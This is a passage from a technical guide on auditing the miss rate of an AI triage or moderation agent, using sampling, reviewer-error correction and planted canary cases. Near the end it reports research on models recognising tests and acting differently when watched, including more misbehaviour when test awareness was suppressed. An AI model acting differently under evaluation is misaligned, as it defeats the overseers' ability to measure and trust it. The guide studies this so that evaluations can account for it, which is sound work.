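| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | Q2 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
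| Facebook, violent and graphic content | Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | Q2 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |
| YouTube, all covered policies together | Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

YouTube's rate was 0.63–0.72% at the end of 2017. It isn't comparable with Meta's figures, because each of those covers a single type of violation.

These figures are shares of all views, not miss rates. The equivalent in the running example is the 100 missed problems divided by all 100,000 items, or 0.1%. This share equals the miss rate times the base rate, so it can change when users post more or less violating content, even if moderation stays the same. For example, the share for violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both Facebook and Instagram between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributes the increase to real-world events.

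Changes in measurement can also look like changes in moderation. Measured nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, which Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes to new reviewer training and procedures. Meta also announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, and in the next one, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement, but part of the fall could come from the new measurement method. At YouTube, stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

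### How YouTube divides its sample

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes how YouTube stratified its sample. A classifier gave videos risk scores, and YouTube divided views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without a score, such as very recent uploads. Barnett had no access to YouTube's data, but worked through the method on an invented population, sampling 4,000 views a day.

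| Group | Share of views | Violating | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 80% | 0.05% | 52.5% |
| Low risk | 10% | 0.5% | 20.7% |
| Middle risk | 5% | 1% | 14.6% |
| High risk | 1% | 5% | 6.4% |
| No score | 4% | 0.25% | 5.9% |

The estimate has a standard error of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. More than half the reviews still go to the safest group, which contains a fifth of the violating views. Splitting each scored group in two would lower the standard error only to 0.052, so a team gains little from many groups.

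The best split depends on violation rates that nobody knows in advance. YouTube started from a guess and recalculated the split every day from the rates it had found over the previous 90 days. Barnett suggested also looking at a shorter period, such as 30 days, because a 90-day average reacts slowly when rates change quickly. A security team with far fewer reviews would need a longer period to find any misses in its safest group.

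### Pinterest's sample: one model selects, another labels

Pinterest uses risk scores without dividing posts into groups. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has run daily for over a year. Each post gets a sampling weight:

weight = views × (risk score + a small constant)

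The risk score comes from the models that Pinterest uses for enforcement. The constant ensures that even a post with a score near zero can enter the sample, and posts without a score get a typical one. The chance p that a given draw selects a post is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The estimate is then

prevalence = Σ (views × y ÷ p) ÷ Σ (views ÷ p)

where both sums cover the sampled posts and y is 1 for a violating post. This is a relative of the Horvitz-Thompson estimator for samples that can draw the same post twice. Because the weight already includes the views, they cancel out, and each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its risk score plus the constant. A post with a score of 0.1 counts about nine times as much as one with a score of 0.9.

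In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples of the same size drawn by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 posts, of which 0.5% violated the rules, to test how heavily to favor risky posts. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Squaring the score narrowed it by about another 15%, but raising it to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With the fourth power, the sample includes very few low-scoring posts, and any violating post among them gets a very large weight, as in the 900–100 split.

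They also made the simulated score worse at separating violating posts from harmless ones. The interval widened by 27% and then by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average. A security team could therefore keep using an old scoring model while attacks change, as long as it monitors the width of its intervals.

A language model then labels the sampled posts, using a policy description that experts have reviewed. Each label costs about 95% less than one from human review, so Pinterest can afford 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each policy. With samples of that size, Pinterest can reliably detect a week-to-week change of 5–6.5% in the prevalence of violations of a policy.

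When violations are rare, cheap labels from a model can include as many false positives as real violations. For example, if 0.1% of views are violating and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of the views it flags are harmless. Pinterest therefore has people check a random part of each sample and chooses prompts mainly to reduce false positives.

The labeled sample can also show whether a change to the product exposes users to more violating content. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, use it to work out how often posts with a given risk score violate the rules. They then apply those rates to the scores of all posts shown in an experiment, with no further labeling. The system covers about 100 experiments a day. A security team could compare two versions of its agent in the same way, but the comparison would not count misses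 that the score cannot detect.

### What weighting by views hides

Meta states that prevalence is based on the assumption that harm is proportional to views. A moderation agent can therefore miss more posts while prevalence falls. Suppose a platform has 100 million views a month and its agent misses 100 violating posts. One of them gets 90,000 views and the other 99 get 10,000 in total, so prevalence is 0.10%. The next month, the agent catches the popular post but misses 198 small ones with 20,000 views in total. Prevalence falls to 0.02%, although the number of missed posts has almost doubled.

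That may describe the harm of a gory video fairly, but a threat or an intimate photo can do great damage when only ten people see it, if one of them is the victim or the victim's employer. Some of the most targeted abuse also happens in private messages, which Meta leaves out of the measure.

An average over views also doesn't show how the harm is distributed among people. A thousand violating views could be one view each for a thousand users or a hundred views each for ten. Dobi and colleagues propose a second measure, the share of daily users who saw at least one violating post, but leave its full development to future work.

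Percentages can also make a large total seem small. When YouTube introduced the violative view rate, it declined to say how many times people had watched violating videos, the NZ Herald reported. At a rate of 0.08%, 800,000 of every billion views are of violating videos.

To estimate how many posts its agent missed, a platform is better off drawing a separate sample of posts. It could instead reuse the existing sample and divide each post's weight by its views, but posts with few views would be rare in that sample and carry very large weights, and posts that nobody has viewed yet would have no chance of selection.

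## Making sure the reviewer is right

The audit estimates so far assume that the reviewer's verdict is correct. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this assumption explicit, arguing that a poor classifier cannot bias a stratified sample because a human makes the final decision. That is true only if the human is right. When real problems are rare, even a careful reviewer makes enough mistakes to make the count unreliable.

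### How a 1% error rate multiplies the estimate by ten

Suppose a reviewer recognizes 90% of real problems (the sensitivity) and correctly judges 99% of harmless items to be harmless (the specificity). The table shows what would happen if this reviewer judged all 90,000 dismissals in the running example.

| | Real problem | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed items | 100 | 89,900 | 90,000 |
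| Items the reviewer flags | 90 | 899 | 989 |

The reviewer would report a wrong-dismissal rate of 1.1%, ten times the true rate of 0.11%. The agent's recall would appear to be 400 out of 1,389, or 29%, when it is really 80%.

Almost all of this error comes from the false flags. A reviewer who overlooked 10% of real problems but never flagged a harmless item would report 90 missed problems, close to the true number. Stratified sampling doesn't help. In the earlier audit of 400 suspicious and 600 ordinary dismissals, this reviewer would wrongly flag about six of the ordinary ones. Each represents 135 dismissals, so together they would add about 810 nonexistent missed problems to the estimate.

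### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen gave a correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it from the two ways an item can be flagged:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

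Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, this gives (0.01099 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.11%, which is correct. But the calculation uses the whole pile and exact error rates, which a real audit doesn't have. A sample of 1,000 dismissals would produce about 11 flags, ten of them false, and each extra flag would raise the corrected estimate by about 101 missed problems.

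| Items flagged out of 1,000 | Corrected estimate of missed problems |
|---|---|
| 8 | −202 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 101 |
| 14 | 404 |

All four results are quite likely, and about a third of such audits would give a negative number. The standard error is about 333 missed problems, compared with 95 for a reviewer who makes no mistakes.

The team also has to estimate the reviewer's error rates by testing it on items with known answers. If the team assumes a specificity of 99% and the true figure is 98.9%, the corrected estimate will average about 200 missed problems instead of 100. If the true figure is 99.1%, the estimate will average about zero. Measuring specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless test items. Sensitivity matters much less. If the team assumes the reviewer catches 90% of problems and it really catches 80%, the estimate only falls from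 100 to 89.

A 2020 coronavirus study had this problem. Researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests (1.5%) came back positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the official count. The test had given two false positives on 401 samples known to be negative, a rate of 0.5%, but that result is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of 1.5%, which would explain all 50 positives. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, allowed for this uncertainty and got a 95% interval of 0% to 1.8%.

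The correction works much better when the condition is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) describes a classifier that marked 26.1% of add-on "skills" for AI agents as vulnerable. Its specificity was 94.2%, far worse than the reviewer's above, yet the correction moved the estimate only to 26.5%. Because so many skills were vulnerable, the classifier missed about as many as it falsely flagged.

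### Re-checking every flagged item

The quickest way to correct false flags is to have a second person check everything the first reviewer flags. In an audit of 1,000 dismissals, that means checking about 11 items, which takes less than two hours at ten minutes each.

If the second person clears every false flag and confirms every real problem, the estimate for the whole pile falls from 989 to 90. If they confirm only 90% of the real problems and also confirm 10% of the false flags, it falls to 171. Items that misled one reviewer may well mislead another, so the second person should have more experience, more time or more evidence than the first.

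Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, used a similar check on their company's food-ordering agent. Reviewers raised 147 suspected issues in one batch of conversations, and a verifier then tried to refute each one. Only 85 were confirmed, so the first count was 73% higher than the final one.

Re-checking flagged items cannot recover problems that the first reviewer overlooked. But once the false flags are gone, the correction becomes much simpler and more stable:

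true rate ≈ confirmed rate ÷ sensitivity

Here the sensitivity must cover both steps, because the second person can also reject a real problem. When an audit finds nothing, the upper limit on missed problems must also be divided by the sensitivity. If a perfect reviewer finds no problems in a sample of 1,000 dismissals, the pile could still contain up to 270 missed problems. That limit rises to 300 if the reviewer catches 90% of problems, and to 540 if the reviewer catches half.

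### Microsoft's trial: analysts who see the agent's verdict

How sensitive reviewers are can depend heavily on whether they can see the agent's verdict. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested an agent that triages emails employees report as suspicious. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the agent. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside the company, and each judged 25 emails.

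| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Agent's verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Aware | 56 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Visible |
| Blind | 59 | "Malicious" verdicts first | Hidden |

The emails came from a set of 93, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors by altering some verdicts. To make a false "not malicious" verdict convincing, Bono attached a generic explanation that fitted the email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the agent's explanation for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict.

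| Analyst's error | Aware | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged a harmless email that the agent had correctly cleared | 14% | 35% |

Each analyst saw one altered email of this kind, so the miss rates represent about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. Seeing the verdict made analysts more likely to answer "not malicious", whether or not that was right.

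The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. In the Aware group, the altered email was the only malicious one among the last 20, whereas the Control group saw malicious emails throughout the queue. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. Bono does not report how often the Blind group missed the altered emails.

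### Should people review the agent's benign verdicts?

Bono concludes that analysts need not read the emails that the agent judges benign. They tend to agree with those verdicts, so reading the emails takes a lot of time for little benefit. This supports Microsoft's existing design, in which the agent closes such emails by itself.

The trial's own figures suggest a larger benefit. If an agent has 80% recall, as in one of Bono's scenarios, analysts who read only the emails it passes on confirm 88% of the malicious ones, so the process catches 70% of attacks. If they also read the rest with the agent's verdicts visible, they would catch 54% of its misses, raising the total to 81%. With the verdicts hidden, the total would be about 87%, assuming the Control group's miss rate of 17%.

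This extra detection takes a lot of time. Reading only the emails that the agent judged malicious let analysts find 3 to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group, depending on the scenario. For routine work, Bono's conclusion may therefore be reasonable, especially where attacks are rare.

A small audit is instead meant to estimate how many attacks the agent misses. The trial is evidence against showing the auditor the agent's verdict, not against auditing. Microsoft evidently checks benign verdicts itself, since Bono writes that 80% recall is close to the company's internal measurements on large random samples.

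The exact miss rates may not carry over to other queues. All the altered "not malicious" verdicts came from ten emails, so a few unusually deceptive ones could have had a large effect. Bono also dropped 13 participants' responses because their scores were very low.

The professionals in the Control group flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared. The scoring encouraged false flags by giving four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one. The participants also worked from screenshots and files instead of live systems. A normal audit should produce fewer false flags, but the 1% in the running example may be optimistic.

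### People miss more when problems are rare

Only one in 900 dismissals in the running example is a real problem, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in an early experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, searchers missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

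*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before they answered "present", but their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Radiologists and airport screeners were not reliably less affected than novices. The average increase in the evidence people demanded was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, but smaller studies tended to report bigger increases, which may be a sign of publication bias. Few of the studies used target rates below 1%, so the size of the effect at one in 900 is uncertain.

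Most of this research is about finding an object in an image. Sawyer and Hancock found a similar effect with malicious emails, although Kaspersky points out that they tested only 33 people, all students.

Reviewers can also make the opposite error, because people who sort items without learning whether they were right may widen a category as its members become rarer. An auditor who has seen 500 harmless alerts might start to flag ordinary oddities. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback after each item prevents this but strengthens the tendency to answer "absent". Auditors usually get no feedback on ordinary items, so a team can't assume which way its reviewers will err.

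### Mixing known problems into an audit batch

A team can measure the drift, and partly counteract it, by adding known real problems to the batch. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a T or an O among similar letters. In some blocks, the researchers added displays that always contained a target, and pointed out the target after the student had answered. In one experiment, this raised detection of the ordinary rare targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without significantly increasing false alarms. An earlier method, which used short bursts of frequent targets, did increase false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

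When the researchers added only Ts as targets, students got better at finding Ts but not Os, and vice versa. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that this happened because students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen most often. So a security team that adds only phishing emails might not make its reviewers any better at noticing stolen accounts.

In the running example, adding 50 known problems to 1,000 sampled dismissals would raise the share of real problems in the batch from 0.1% to about 5%. The team leaves these 50 out of its estimate of missed problems and uses them to measure the reviewer's sensitivity. If the reviewer flags 45 and the second check confirms them all, the sensitivity is 90%, with an interval of 79% to 96%.

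The best cases to add to the reviewer's batch are real problems that the same agent wrongly dismissed in the past, because obvious attacks would overstate the reviewer's accuracy. The added cases also need the same format and recent dates as the rest of the batch, or the reviewer will recognize them. They test only the reviewer, so testing the agent requires planting cases in the live queue before the agent decides.

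### Hiding the verdict and using two reviewers

A blind review hides the agent's verdict, its reasons and any tag that reveals them from the reviewer. In *Governance by Evidence* (2025), a human reviewer checked a sample of 1,000 from an automated analysis of research papers. The reviewer saw the source material but not the AI's labels or explanations.

If the batch contains only dismissals, the reviewer knows that the agent dismissed every item, even with the label removed. The team should mix in some items that the agent passed along, as Grossman and Cormack do when they shuffle documents from several piles.

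The reviewer also needs to search the logs independently. If the agent searched for the wrong username, its file will contain no sign of an attack, and a reviewer who reads only that file will probably agree with the agent. After recording a verdict, the reviewer can read the agent's reasoning to find out what went wrong.

Some teams have two people judge every item separately and a third settle their disagreements. If each of the first two catches 90% of real problems and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 99%. In practice their mistakes may overlap, and Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not.

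Double reading also uses time that could go into a larger sample. With 2,000 readings, a team could have two people judge 1,000 dismissals, or one person judge 2,000. Leaving aside the short second check of flagged items, the standard error would be about 95 missed problems with two reviewers and 71 with one, even after correcting for the single reviewer's 90% sensitivity. In the running example, a larger sample with a re-check of every flag is therefore better. Double reading is more useful when reviewers often disagree about what counts as a real problem.

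### Language models as reviewers

A language model could review all 90,000 dismissals, which would remove the sampling error, but false flags would still be a problem. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a specificity of 96.8%. With the same error rates, a model reviewer in the running example would flag 3.3% of dismissals, 30 times the true rate. A better model might make far fewer mistakes, but showing a specificity of at least 99.9% would take a test with about 3,000 harmless items, even if the model flagged none of them.

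The model may also overlook the same problems as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge tends to accept a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family. Using another company's model may not solve this, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Adding more judges also helps less than one would expect from their number, according to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026). Having the agent review its own work can be even worse. On ALERT-BENCH, self-review changed more verdicts from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

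Shared errors make the agent look better than it is. Suppose the agent caught 400 real problems and missed 100. A model reviewer catches 90% of real problems in a general test but only 40% of those the agent missed, so it finds 40 of them after people remove its false flags. Dividing 40 by the general sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 44 missed problems, which puts the agent's recall at 90% instead of 80%. The team must therefore measure the reviewer's sensitivity on problems that this agent missed.

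A model can also describe a problem in its notes without the system counting it. Zhang and colleagues found that the automatic quality check on their ordering agent failed none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125. It could score only three qualities, so it filed nearly all its notes about carts and order confirmations under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail decision ignored those scores and depended on crashes and a few fixed rules. If a check never flags a defect, no statistical correction can recover the number of defects from its results.

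Another approach combines the model's verdicts with human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes a method called PPI++, which in this setting works as follows:

estimate = rate found by people in a sample + λ × (model's flag rate overall − model's flag rate in that sample)

The second part adjusts for a sample that happens to contain unusually many or few suspicious items, and λ controls the size of the adjustment. If people label a random sample correctly, the method doesn't need separate estimates of the model's sensitivity and specificity. But the method lowers the standard error only slightly when most of the model's flags are false. With 1,000 human labels and a model that has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the best λ would lower it from 95 missed problems to about 91.

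The same model is much more useful for choosing which dismissals people review. It would flag 989 of the 90,000 dismissals, and people reviewing all of those could find up to 90 of the 100 missed problems. Reviewing 989 dismissals at random would find about one. People would find fewer of the missed problems among the flagged dismissals if the model made many of the same errors as the agent. As in any stratified audit, the team still needs a random sample of the unflagged dismissals, reviewed by people who cannot see the agent's or the model's verdict.

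## Planting known problems in the live queue

A random audit takes a lot of reviewing because only one dismissal in 900 is a real problem, and the reviewer has to recognize that problem. A team can avoid both difficulties by planting known problems in the queue and counting how many the agent dismisses. These seeded cases, or canaries, look like ordinary items to the agent. They test the agent, unlike the altered verdicts Bono used to test analysts.

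Suppose the team in the running example plants 100 cases in a month and the agent dismisses 20. The miss rate on the planted cases is 20%, with a 95% interval of 13% to 29%. To find 20 misses by random audit, reviewers would have to read about 18,000 dismissals, which would take 3,000 hours. The live queue's base rate doesn't affect the result for planted cases, because the team decides how many real problems to plant.

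| Cases planted | Dismissed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 11–33% |
| 100 | 20 | 13–29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16–24% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 18–23% |

Seeding also reveals changes quickly. If the miss rate rose from 20% one month to 40% the next, planting 100 cases each month would show a statistically significant difference nearly nine times out of ten. Randomly auditing 1,000 dismissals each month would find about one miss in the first month and two in the second, too few to detect the change.

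The team can also estimate how many natural problems the agent missed, using the number that analysts confirmed:

missed problems = confirmed problems × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate)

In the running example, this gives 400 × 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 100, with a range of about 60 to 160. The estimate is valid only if the agent misses natural problems as often as planted ones.

### How to plant a case

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyzes evidence for the city's police, has planted mock cases among its real ones since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure, and a team can adapt much of it for an agent.

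The team should draw planted cases from problems the agent missed in the past and from confirmed problems of every type. Using only past misses would probably make the estimated miss rate too high, and using only problems the agent caught would make it too low. The team then changes names, addresses, times and wording so the agent can't find the original case in its records.

Each case also needs matching evidence in every log the agent can search. Otherwise the agent may dismiss the case because its searches find nothing, and the team will count its own omission as the agent's mistake. The Houston lab traced every unexpected result to errors in preparing the samples. In one instance, its staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs.

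Planted cases should arrive at random times through the normal intake. The Houston staff took mock evidence to the police property room to get an ordinary barcode and filed requests in the names of officers who had agreed. Analysts still recognized some blood samples because several kits with consecutive case numbers arrived together. A script that planted ten alerts every Monday at 9:00 would create a similar pattern.

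A small group outside the team that runs the agent should keep a sealed list of the planted cases and their correct answers. In Houston, a separate quality division prepares the cases and reports directly to senior management. Someone on duty must be able to open the list at any hour, in case a planted alert sets off an emergency response.

The team also has to keep planted problems from causing real consequences, such as locked accounts, calls to customers and reports to the police. The Houston lab keeps mock DNA profiles out of the national database. Elastic's planted intrusion uses the digital fingerprint of a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design, so the test involves no real malware. The agent opens real chat channels during the test, and the test program archives them afterwards.

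Finally, the team removes the planted cases from the case history, the training data and the monthly count of confirmed problems. This matters especially for an agent like Elastic's, which consults past verdicts. If an analyst closes a planted attack as "test, no action needed", the agent gains a precedent for dismissing a real attack of the same kind.

### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have used this method for decades. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was a projection. If it was, the screener checks the bag again without it. The projections measure screeners' performance and counteract people's tendency to overlook rare targets. UK regulations provide for the system in cabin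 baggage screening. The defense technology company QinetiQ says in *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* that it has supported the system for more than 20 years.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed nearly 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. At first, about 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. By the last six months, the same reliability required 189 projections per screener, because so many screeners were scoring near the maximum. Similarly, planted cases that an agent almost always catches are of little use for comparing two versions of it.

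The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on projections had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower rate than for projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who catches 90% of projections to catch 90% of real threats. The projections were therefore better for ranking screeners than for estimating how many real threats they would miss.

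One possible reason is that some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software placed the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it placed the threat in a bag.

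These flaws had a small effect on detection. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same images. Threats lying at an odd angle to the other items were easier to find. Without this flaw, the airport's miss rate on projections would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Most of the gap between projections and covert tests probably has other causes, such as how well the smugglers hid the items or how familiar the screeners were with the stored images.

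### Hidden tests for moderators and labelers

Content moderation teams use a similar method, called "reverse quality sampling", in which they send posts with known answers through the regular review process, as TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* explains. Old posts may not resemble what reviewers see now, and they are hard to disguise if reviewers also look at the user's history. Pinterest measures both human moderators and language models against a set of posts labeled by experts, according to *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026).

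Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes hidden tests for three people who transcribe, translate and label calls to a health hotline in Mozambique. Each batch of 30 calls contains three that trusted colleagues have already labeled. The system saves a copy of the trusted answer when a call enters a batch, so later edits can't change anyone's score. A security team should likewise lock the correct answer before the agent sees a planted case, because the team may otherwise be tempted to reclassify an embarrassing miss as harmless.

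Reusing planted cases can expose them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020) designed a browser plug-in that lets online workers pool information about the questions they have seen. Test questions come from a small set, so they recur more often than other questions and the plug-in can flag them. In simulations based on real work logs, workers who answered only the flagged questions carefully could finish in as little as a fifth of the usual time, while their average accuracy on test questions stayed above the 70% pass mark. An agent that can search past cases could find such repeats by itself.

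*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should equal the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. For an agent that reviews 100,000 items, that would be 316 planted cases. If the agent missed 20% of them, its true miss rate would probably be between about 16% and 25%. The rule was designed for human labelers, so it is only a rough guide for agents.

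### Simulated attacks in security operations

A security team can plant an alert directly in the queue, which tests only the agent, or run a harmless simulated attack on a real machine, which also tests the detection rules. The team should therefore record simulated attacks that raise no alert separately from the agent's misses. Almost half of the attacks in Canale's simulation raised no alert.

Companies sell tools that run such simulations automatically, but a triage system may recognize the tools. MalcomVetter writes in *How we handle Attack Simulations* that Wirespeed's automated alert triage system checks for the signatures of most simulation tools and notes any match, but still investigates and escalates the case. MalcomVetter warns against dismissing the alerts as "obvious testing activity" because real attackers copy the methods of professional testers.

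An agent that dismisses such an alert may be following its instructions, because the definition suggested earlier for the running example excludes authorized tests from real problems. The team can remove the tool's recognizable traces, or tell the agent to escalate every suspected test unless a named person has confirmed it. If the team does neither, the miss rate will include dismissals that were correct under its own rules.

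### Reweighting the results by type

As in a replay, the overall miss rate depends on the mix of cases, so the team has to correct it if the planted mix differs from the natural one. Suppose the team plants 50 cases of each type, to measure rare types as well as common ones:

| Type of problem | Planted | Dismissed | Miss rate | Natural problems confirmed | Estimated natural total | Estimated missed |
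|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | 50 | 5 | 10% | 270 | 300 | 30 |
| Stolen account | 50 | 15 | 30% | 105 | 150 | 45 |
| Misuse by an insider | 50 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 150 | 45 | 30% | 400 | 500 | 100 |

The agent dismissed 30% of the planted cases, but it missed an estimated 100 of 500 natural problems, or 20%. The team estimates the natural total for each type by dividing the number of confirmed problems by one minus the miss rate for that type. Weighting the types by confirmed problems alone would give 18%, because the types the agent misses most would count too little.

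Some of these estimates are very uncertain. For misuse by insiders, the interval for the miss rate is 37% to 63%, so the agent could have missed from 14 to 43 natural cases. If the team plants no cases of a type, it learns nothing about the agent's miss rate for that type.

### Comparing planted cases with natural ones

Reweighting can't correct for differences between planted and real problems of the same type. If the planted phishing emails are cruder than real ones, the agent's true miss rate on phishing is probably higher than 10%.

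To look for such differences, the team can mix 50 planted cases with 50 confirmed natural problems of the same types and ask experienced analysts which are planted and why. If the analysts are right about half the time, the planted cases probably look realistic to them. If they do much better, the team can use their reasons to fix the planted cases. In Houston, for example, analysts noticed that the handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer.

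The agent's logs can also be used to compare planted attacks with natural ones. If the agent's searches typically find ten relevant records for a planted attack but only three for a natural one, the planted attacks are probably too easy. Both comparisons leave out natural problems that nobody has caught, which may be the hardest.

A random audit does include those problems. In the running example, an audit of 9,000 dismissals should find about ten misses if the natural miss rate is 20%. If the rate is 40% and analysts have confirmed the same 400 problems, the audit should find about 27. The team could reach 9,000 reviews by pooling nine monthly audits of 1,000.

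### Models can often tell tests from real use

Planted cases may also mislead the team if the agent recognizes them and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models records of tests and of real use and asked them to tell the two apart. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined also differed between test prompts and real ones.

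Realistic tests are harder to recognize. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) recreated ordinary programming tasks in a simulated environment. When models saw a simulated record next to a real one, the best model identified the simulated one only 62% of the time. Models did better when the task itself was suspicious, such as a chance to sabotage safety research. Planted alerts have an advantage because both the task and the environment can closely match the agent's normal work.

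Recognizing a test doesn't always change a model's behavior. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. However, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it more likely to misbehave in some planted scenarios.

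These studies mostly concern safety tests, so their results may not apply to sorting alerts. An agent that suspects a test might investigate more carefully, which would make the measured miss rate too low, or dismiss the alert as a harmless exercise, which would make it too high.

People may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026) reports on an analysis which found that firearms examiners at the Houston lab were 43.5% more likely to answer "inconclusive" when they recognized a planted case. Other researchers dispute the finding, and the journal that published it is investigating concerns about the paper.

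### Checking whether recognition affects the result

The simplest check is to search the agent's notes for remarks about being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam makes such remarks in safety tests and in real use. A security team can compare planted and natural alerts in the same way. A higher rate on planted alerts suggests that the agent can tell they are planted. A lack of remarks doesn't show that it can't, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

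The team can also show the agent's model pairs of planted and natural cases and ask which is planted, as Souly and colleagues did. It should word the question in several ways, since Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance with another. If the model can't tell the cases apart, recognition is unlikely to matter much. If it can, it may still not have noticed the difference during triage. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) makes the same point about asking a model afterwards.

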